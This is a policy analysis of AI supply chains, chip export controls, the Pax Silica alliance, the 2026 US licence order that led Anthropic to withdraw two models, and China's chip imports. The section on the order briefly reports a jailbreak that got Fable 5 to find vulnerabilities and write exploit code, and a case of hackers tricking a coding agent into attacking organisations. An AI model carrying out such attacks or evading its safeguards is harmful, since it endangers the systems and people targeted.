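Stockpiles could help sooner. Early in 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion public-private plan to buy and store critical minerals for civilian industry (Industrial Info, 2026). The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. But governments would have to fill it before any Chinese embargo, and China is the main seller.

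Allies can supply some of the rest. Australia has large mining projects, Malaysia is expanding its refining, and Japan and South Korea plan to make more magnets. The United States has signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals, but most aren't legally binding.

New factories also need machinery and skilled people. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for *grain boundary diffusion*, which improves magnets by adding heavy rare earths where they help most. The company's version reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese one. China's suspended October rules also cover some processing equipment, so companies planning factories have good reason to buy what they can before 10 January.

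The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. It also estimates that China's October controls, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production at risk. The loss to GDP would be smaller, because the $6.5 trillion is the value of goods that contain rare earths, such as cars, and because companies would find some substitutes. Even if the true loss were a tenth as large, the $60 billion would be worth spending to remove a 10% chance of a single year-long embargo.

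### How long China's leverage will last

China's power over rare earths may be temporary. Its share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, sees "encouraging signs of progress". The $60 billion that other countries need to invest is less than a tenth of the $630 billion that chipmakers have committed to American projects. Catching up in advanced chips will probably be harder for China than learning to make magnets will be for other countries. If so, the United States' position will improve over time, and it should avoid giving up permanent advantages in chips to solve a temporary shortage of magnets.

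Data centres also use far fewer magnets than the car industry. In an embargo, the government could reserve scarce magnets for AI hardware and weapons. That would protect the AI build-out but harm carmakers and their workers, which is the kind of choice an AI-first policy requires. But the shortages of 2025 suggest that a president would find it hard to let car factories close for the sake of data centres.

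Rhodium's scenarios suggest that chip controls will affect the gap in compute most predictably in 2027, before MP Materials opens its second factory. People who support strict controls because they expect AI to start improving itself soon therefore most want the United States to maintain those controls in the years when China can still do the most damage by withholding magnets.

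## Pax Silica and the export of American AI

Besides importing rare earths, the United States relies on its allies for a large share of the chips, memory and chipmaking machinery that American AI needs, and for many of its customers. The Trump administration has mostly concluded that other countries need American AI badly enough to accept harder terms on trade, investment and China, though someone who puts AI first could instead conclude that the United States should treat its allies better because it relies on them.

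### Tiers of access

Joe Biden's administration had planned to decide who gets American chips by sorting countries according to trust. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) came out a week before Biden left office and covered advanced chips and the parameters of some closed AI models. Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, counts 18 trusted countries and about 150 that faced a cap:

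| | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
| Tier 2 | About 150 others, including India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A cap for each country |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The cap was a total processing score of 790 million per country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That is about 50,000 H200s or 22,000 B200s, and a country could double it by making security commitments to the US government.

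Approved companies could go well beyond the cap. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that an approved company from a Tier 2 country could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, and one from a Tier 1 country could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a capped country. So the plan mainly gave an incentive to adopt American security standards or to let an American cloud company build the data centre.

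Many friendly governments disliked being in Tier 2. The UAE, India and Singapore objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The plan also split the European Union, putting ten members in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2.

BIS gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the rules. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind them.

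### Chips for the Gulf

Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. Two days later the United States and the UAE agreed on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run data centres and sell cloud services. In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Press reports said the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That is more than twenty times the number of B200s the cap would have allowed it over three years.

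Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati AI company G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, which are newer than the B200. G42's allowance is 7% of the reported yearly figure, although American companies such as Microsoft had separate licences for their own sites in the UAE.

G42 is also the best evidence that the United States can use chip exports to secure alignment. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* cites G42's removal of Huawei equipment as part of the company's move towards the United States. But G42 had few alternatives, since China couldn't have supplied as many chips of the same quality.

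The deals put a lot of compute close to a war. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the conflict with Iran stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. A campus in Abu Dhabi adds to the compute that American companies run, but it would be much harder to defend than one in Texas.

### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose a package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government selects proposals and supports them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, written earlier that year, argues that export promotion should be a third part of AI strategy, alongside building AI at home and keeping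 key resources from China.

Selling a package makes sense if the goal is lasting market share. A country that buys only chips can run Chinese models on them. If a country's hospitals and ministries run on an American package, replacing any one layer is expensive. Customers can see this too, which gives them a reason to buy the layers separately.

The Atlantic Council points out that foreign companies appear ineligible to join these groups, although some American firms had asked the government to admit trusted ones. In February 2026 a White House official announced an initiative to integrate partner countries' national champions into the American stack, but the Commerce Department's guidance the next month didn't mention it. Allies can therefore buy through the programme and sell parts to the American companies in it, but their own AI companies gain little.

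As part of a trade deal, the EU said in an August 2025 joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security requirements with America's. The United States said it would try to make such exports easier once those requirements were in place.

The purchase pledge matters less than it sounds. Most of the buyers would be private companies, which the EU can't order to buy anything. They would probably spend that much anyway, since American companies' competitors don't sell enough comparable chips. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany doesn't count as an export in American customs data, so the pledge would do little to reduce the American goods deficit, which the trade deal was supposed to address.

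### What Pax Silica's members signed

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as the front end of the effort to promote the American stack. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the start and 25 by August 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list the ten that joined around the June summit in Washington:

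| | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Two of the seven founders, Israel and Singapore, would have been in Tier 2 under Biden's plan, and so would India, Qatar and the UAE. Critics fault the initiative for leaving out Canada and Mexico, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Mexico supplies about as much of America's imported AI hardware as Taiwan does.

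The declaration isn't legally binding. Its text, which the Australian Department of Industry published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), lists what the signatories "encourage", "seek" or "intend". They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. No clause sets a deadline, promises money or provides a way to settle disputes. The text doesn't mention China or forbid members to join anything else.

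At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, told the meeting that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

The projects have been small so far. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan, a training scheme with Stanford University and PaxPass, a $50 million platform meant to speed AI hardware through customs by checking shippers in advance, starting in Panama. The $50 million is tiny compared with the $143 billion of processing units that the United States imported in six months. Bean, who supports Pax Silica, finds few tangible results and wants firm contracts by its first anniversary this month.

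### The letter about Chinese membership

China has a rival organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It promotes wider access to AI, open models and a larger role for developing countries in setting rules. Brazil, Indonesia and Russia are among the founders. Kazakhstan, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration three weeks earlier, is the only country known to have joined both.

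In August, Reuters disclosed a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, the draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that members of Pax Silica couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

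The State Department doesn't seem to have sent the draft letter, which had no date, and it refused to comment on it. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece in The Astana Times, says the letter was still unsent on 9 November. So the reactions are to a leak, and nobody has formally answered the letter.

Kazakhstan said nothing about the draft in public and kept working with both sides. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days after the leak, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed to build an AI platform with China's. Uzbekistan belongs to WAICO and wants more American technology. An Uzbek presidential aide said openly that American companies offer the most advanced chips and models, that China's open models are much cheaper, and that "we would like to have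 access to both".

In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), an American official defended the demand, saying it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to China's competing vision. The concern has some basis, because Pax Silica offers members faster shipping of goods that smugglers want to get to China.

Kazakhstan gives a concrete reason to worry. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips at Data Center Valley, in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, more than four times Kazakhstan's basic cap under the tier plan. In July, Kazakhstan also signed agreements with Chinese companies with a stated value of more than $15 billion. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties*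 (2026) lists projects at the same site among them.

But leaving WAICO wouldn't remove any Chinese companies from Ekibastuz. The United States can address that risk more directly by attaching conditions to the chips, as its November 2026 rule on remote access already does. A ban on dual membership adds a test of loyalty and might drive away a country that the United States recruited for its minerals.

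### Have tariffs cost the United States cooperation?

The United States has also imposed tariffs on the countries its chip controls depend on. In 2025 Axios warned that Canada was looking to Europe for partnership and that Europe and China were talking more. If allies had responded to the tariffs by breaking with Washington on technology, the damage would be obvious by now.

Most of them bargained instead. The EU prepared counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them after its deal. Canada retaliated but dropped most of its counter-tariffs in September 2025. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. Both were also founding members of Pax Silica. The Netherlands at first chose not to join, despite repeated American requests, but signed in June 2026. No signatory is known to have left.

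This record supports the administration, but the signatures are weak evidence because a government that fears tariffs has good reason to sign a document that places no burden on it. Asia Times suggests that Japan and South Korea joined partly to keep the Trump administration happy. Tariffs could therefore increase membership even as real cooperation falls.

Cooperation is better tested when it costs an ally money. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. A Dutch court ruling showed that American officials had said the company would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempt from American restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and blamed mismanagement. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short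 of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after Washington had suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of the truce with Beijing.

Tariffs evidently didn't stop the Dutch from taking a step that suited the United States. But that step led to a dispute that hurt the Dutch, and Washington then settled it on its own behalf, so the Dutch may be slower to act next time.

American chip sales to China probably also make cooperation harder. A Dutch or Japanese minister who asks companies to give up sales in China has to explain why Nvidia can sell H200s there.

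The tariffs also contradict the declaration. It calls coordination "essential" to protecting investment from overcapacity, which allies could read as a promise to work together against China. Yet USTR proposed excess-capacity tariffs on five signatories (the EU, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea).

The most likely harm from American tariffs on allies is slower and weaker cooperation on export controls. Allies rarely abolish a control out of anger, since they have their own reasons to fear a stronger Chinese military, but they can take longer to adopt the next one, enforce it loosely or allow more exceptions. For example, they may hesitate if the United States asks them to stop repairing machines already sold to Chinese factories, because their companies would lose years of revenue. This harm is hard to observe, since nobody can show how much faster the allies would have moved without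 tariffs. Even a small delay could matter more for the gap in compute than anything in the Pax Silica declaration, because foreign machines help determine how many AI chips China can make by 2030.

### Do partners have only two suppliers?

The administration expects partners to choose America because the only alternative is China. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from a United Nations scientific panel that partly support this reasoning. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.

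The American position in chips is very strong. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on H200s, and the first one started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence.

The position is much weaker for models. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, whether or not their government belongs to WAICO. Countries also combine American and Chinese layers. Kazakhstan, for example, has built two language models on Meta's published parameters and another with the Chinese company 01.AI, and it buys OpenAI licences for its teachers.

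The EU wants a third option. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, shortly after the Commission adopted a package that includes a second Chips Act. European chipmaking will take years to expand, but joining an American group to become less dependent on other countries does not fit well with Sacks's idea of the world consolidating around the American stack.

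An ultimatum also requires partners to trust the supplier. Let $A$ be what American technology is worth to a country and $B$ what it would lose by leaving the Chinese group. Let $p$ be the chance that the United States cuts it off if it stays in both groups, and $s$ the chance that American access continues if it obeys. Obeying is worth $sA$, and staying in both is worth $(1-p)A + B$. The country leaves the Chinese group only if

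$$(s + p - 1)A > B$$

With invented values of 10 for $A$, 4 for $B$ and 50% for $p$, the left side is 5 if the country is certain that American access will continue, so the country leaves the Chinese group. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of losing access anyway, the left side falls to 3, so it stays in both.

For Kazakhstan, $p$ is probably low because the United States wants its minerals. Tariffs that return after a country has negotiated a lower rate reduce $s$. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models, also reduced $s$. That same month, Helberg invited governments to Washington to discuss the opportunities of American AI. China has a similar problem because Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which would reduce $B$. A State Department representative told The National that American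 dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". But a buyer choosing a supplier for its hospitals cares more about whether the service will still work next month than about whether the two goals are compatible.

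## The 2026 licence requirement on foreign use of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic it needed a licence to supply its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The government dropped the requirement 18 days later, but by then allied governments had seen that Washington could cut off a model their hospitals and companies were already using.

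### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong ones and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release |
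| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. Willison (2026), a programmer whose computer was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models kept working.

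Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The explanation came out later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

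Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). People outside the government would need to see that assessment to compare it with Anthropic's tests.

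To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and compute for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard.

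These commitments and the voluntary system of 2 June replaced the licence. Under that system, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler warned that BIS can still restrict the models of developers who don't take part, which makes the system less voluntary than it looks.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an export that might help a hostile country's military intelligence service.

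The government often uses such private letters, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review notes that the military-intelligence regulation covers specific countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

He also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the advice BIS had given on remote access since 2009. BIS returned to the narrower view in its November 2026 rule on renting chips, so the government claimed more power over models in June than over chips five months later.

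An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The court probably no longer needs to rule because the controls have ended, which leaves the government free to try imposing them again.

Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy Departments don't have to approve these letters, although they review ordinary licence applications. So the State Department had no formal say over the order while it was recruiting allies to Pax Silica, its AI supply-chain group.

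### Why a model is easier to cut off than a chip

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the June order was the first time anyone had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls applied to things a customer could keep. Biden's unenforced 2025 framework, for example, covered the *weights*, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models.

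| What the customer has | Effect of a ban on existing customers | How a rival could still get the technology |
|---|---|---|
| A chip | It keeps working, but they can't replace it | Smuggling |
| A copy of a model's weights | It keeps working, but they get no updates | Copying the file |
| Access to a model the developer runs | It stops within hours | Opening an account under a false identity |

Because the developer can switch off a model that stays on its own computers, such a model is the safest kind to sell to a customer who might misuse it, but also the riskiest kind for a trustworthy customer to depend on.

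The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting American services in France wouldn't prevent users from losing access to them. Anthropic would still have to obey American law, as it did in June, when customers who used its models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access.

The council, which advises the French government, saw the order partly as an attempt to stop Chinese developers from *distilling* American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. If so, the United States protected its lead in the best models but gave up some of its share of world markets. The order also made it harder for Americans to use the best American model.

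Exempting allies would reduce the damage to trust, but a Chinese user could then pose as a British one. Giving notice would let customers prepare, but it would also give an attacker time to use the jailbreak. The government could help customers prepare without warning attackers by publishing its criteria in advance. Customers would then know what would trigger a cut-off and who would keep access, but not when it might happen.

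### How allied governments and companies responded

British officials spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the EU also sought an exemption. G7 leaders meeting in France discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). However, when Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

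Many politicians called for *sovereign AI*, meaning models, computing power and data under their own country's control. In Europe they mostly looked to the French company Mistral. Its models trail the American ones, and it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A German member of the European Parliament proposed sharing computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French council saw a chance to recruit foreign researchers from American companies, since the order had barred some of them from using their own employers' models.

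The order gave supporters of existing European technology plans a better argument. The largest plan was a package the European Commission had proposed on 3 June, aimed at €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission hopes to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, but it hasn't confirmed where the money will come from. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure. Britain had also announced its plan before the cut-off, to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 at a cost of £2 billion.

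Open-weight models offer a quicker alternative, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a customer runs itself. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries that fear another cut-off will turn to Chinese models, many of which are open-weight and good enough for most work. But in July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and keep enough computing power to run them.

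Contracts offer weaker protection. A customer can ask for notice, a refund or help with moving to another supplier, but no contract can make Anthropic break American law, so only the US government can guarantee access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate for published criteria, consultation before a cut-off, and exemptions, much as they already do for supplies of energy and weapons.

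### What a middle-sized country can do alone

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a middle-sized country can't keep up with the best models but can make sure it is never without a useful one. Their cost estimates are rough:

| Goal | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train one frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion |
| Buy a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3–5 billion |
| Run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
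| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million |
| Test models and train people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that paid for one model would soon have to pay far more for the next. But better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Matching a model after two years would take only an eighth of the computing power, so a country can always build something like last year's model.

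Britain is well placed for a middle-sized country, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Running a finished model is much easier than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight Kimi K3. At an assumed $30,000 each, 64 chips would cost about $2 million, but a national service would need many such sets.

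An older or weaker model is enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which software to repair first, but it may not be enough against attackers with better models. Woodward and Rogoyski also think a country with little money would gain more security from basic measures, such as installing updates and managing passwords properly, than from training a model.

Self-reliance is also less complete than governments suggest. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that leaves an American cloud company for its own data centre usually still buys American chips.

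Their pessimism about training frontier models applies less to the EU as a whole. If it raised its €422 billion (about $490 billion), a $5 billion cluster would take only 1% of that. The more serious obstacles would be finding enough researchers, electricity and imported chips, and getting member states to agree on who runs the laboratory.

### Did the curbs protect infrastructure?

In July, Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, defended the curbs as brief and meant to protect infrastructure (The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026)).

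The danger he described is real. According to Anthropic, hackers backed by the Chinese state tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations in 2025, and the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Mythos 5 is much better at finding and exploiting flaws. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give any Fable 5 user the same abilities, it made sense to act before they were sure, because waiting could lead to a power cut, while an unnecessary pause would leave customers without access for a few weeks. It also fits Helberg's account that the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

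But for two weeks the order left those same defenders without Mythos 5, and foreign hospitals and power companies without Fable 5. It did nothing about the other models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws. Nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous, because an American criminal remained eligible to use the models while a British security agency was not. A rule based on nationality makes more sense as a defence against foreign spies or Chinese developers than as a response to a faulty safeguard. The new classifier dealt with the fault directly. The ban may have made Anthropic build it faster, but the government could have asked for the repair without cutting off every foreigner.

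### Does a short interruption do lasting harm?

The immediate harm was small. The models were three days old when Anthropic withdrew them, so few customers could have come to depend on them, and older models remained available. Ten more signatories, including the EU, joined Pax Silica around its summit that month. Anthropic now sells *Claude Fable 5.2* directly and through the three largest American cloud companies.

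Any lasting harm would come from what customers expect next. Suppose a hospital group gains $1 million a year by using an American model instead of the best open-weight one, and an unexpected cut-off would cost it $5 million. It should stop using the American model if it expects a cut-off more than one year in five. But suppose it can keep a tested backup for $200,000 a year, which reduces the cost of a cut-off to $500,000. The backup is worth buying if the group expects a cut-off more than about once in 22 years, and the American model is then worth keeping even if a cut-off comes every year. (These numbers are invented.)

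The most likely effect of one short interruption is that careful customers buy a backup. American companies would keep most of their sales, but Washington would have less power over those customers. It would also be harder to lock them into the American stack, which is how David Sacks defines winning.

Satellite navigation is a useful precedent. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Most smartphones now use both, so GPS kept its users, but the United States can no longer leave Europe without satellite navigation. The commercial risk is greater with AI models, because GPS is free, while every task a customer moves to a backup model could cost an American company revenue.

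CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the damage will be hard to undo because the United States now has to persuade others that it is a reliable supplier. That is probably too pessimistic about a single 18-day interruption. A second would do much more damage, because customers could no longer treat the first as a mistake. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown it works, and Kessler's warning to developers supports that prediction.

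Governments and hospitals have the most to lose from a cut-off, so they have the strongest reason to keep a backup or choose another supplier. They are also among the customers that the American AI export programme most needs, because they rarely replace the systems they install.

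## China's own choice between AI, trade and self-reliance

Many of the models that allies could turn to after another American cut-off are Chinese. China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, but when that goal has conflicted with self-reliance, it has usually chosen self-reliance. In 2026 it kept its AI companies from importing hundreds of thousands of American chips that Washington had agreed to let them buy.

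### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep up with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by then.

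*AI Plus*, which the State Council launched in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI in factories, farms, hospitals, shops and government offices. Its targets for the penetration of smart devices and AI agents are 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Progress towards these targets is hard to check, because a factory that adds a chatbot to its website and one that reorganises its production line around AI could both count as adopters.

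China's current five-year plan, the fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for it put a modern industrial system first among the economic tasks and technological self-reliance second, with AI Plus included under self-reliance. The plan aims for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year and for core digital industries to reach 12.5% of GDP by 2030. AI is very important in the plan, but mostly as a way to reach long-standing goals.

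The state's investment funds have similar priorities:

| Fund | Size | What it invests in |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($52 billion) | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | AI companies |
| State venture capital fund (2025) | Meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields |

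### The chips Beijing kept out

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, just after Washington had agreed to license it. China also resisted the H200, on a larger scale, after the United States began licensing it case by case in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by mid-July, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

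Beijing relaxed its position slightly that month. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies that lacked training chips, with self-sufficiency still the aim. The likely total was less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026).

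Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China stayed small. In August, Reuters reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent had received about 10,000 each (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, a huge stockpile of Nvidia chips had built up in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

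| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Total that Beijing might approve, as of July | Under 200,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 10,000 each |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |

China publicly blames the United States for the restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington in November of "overstretching" national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

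Prices give some idea of what Beijing's policy costs Chinese AI companies. By late October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier and an increase of roughly $75,000 per chip. American controls and a worldwide chip shortage explain part of the increase, but releasing 600,000 chips from Hong Kong would surely have lowered the price.

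Chinese companies are also trying to buy much weaker chips. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500s, graphics cards slow enough for Nvidia to sell without breaking American rules. A Korean report, Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026), puts total Chinese orders at more than six million, although Nvidia can make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia has told some customers to expect 5–10% of what they ordered. The orders exaggerate demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. But a similar card that Chinese companies avoided in 2025, because it was too expensive for its performance, has since doubled in price in China.

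### What Chinese chipmakers gained

Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips has fallen to practically nothing. Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers have taken over most of that market. As long as Chinese factories can't meet demand, Beijing's import limits raise Huawei's prices and profits but not its output.

The longer-term benefit is more convincing. A chipmaker that knows the government will reserve part of the market for it can borrow to build factories with less risk. Beijing also wants companies to use Chinese chips for *inference* (running finished models) and save Nvidia chips for training. This is sensible because inference needs less from each chip. Every company that moves its inference to Huawei's chips also has to adapt its software to them, which makes the next move easier. Huang's argument about CUDA relies on the same effect, but here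 it favors Huawei instead of Nvidia.

China publishes its total chip output, but most of those chips go into appliances, cars and phones. The best public guide to its AI chip output is a Huawei plan that Bloomberg reported in September 2025. Huawei intended to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million *dies*, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for the whole Ascend range. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Cs.

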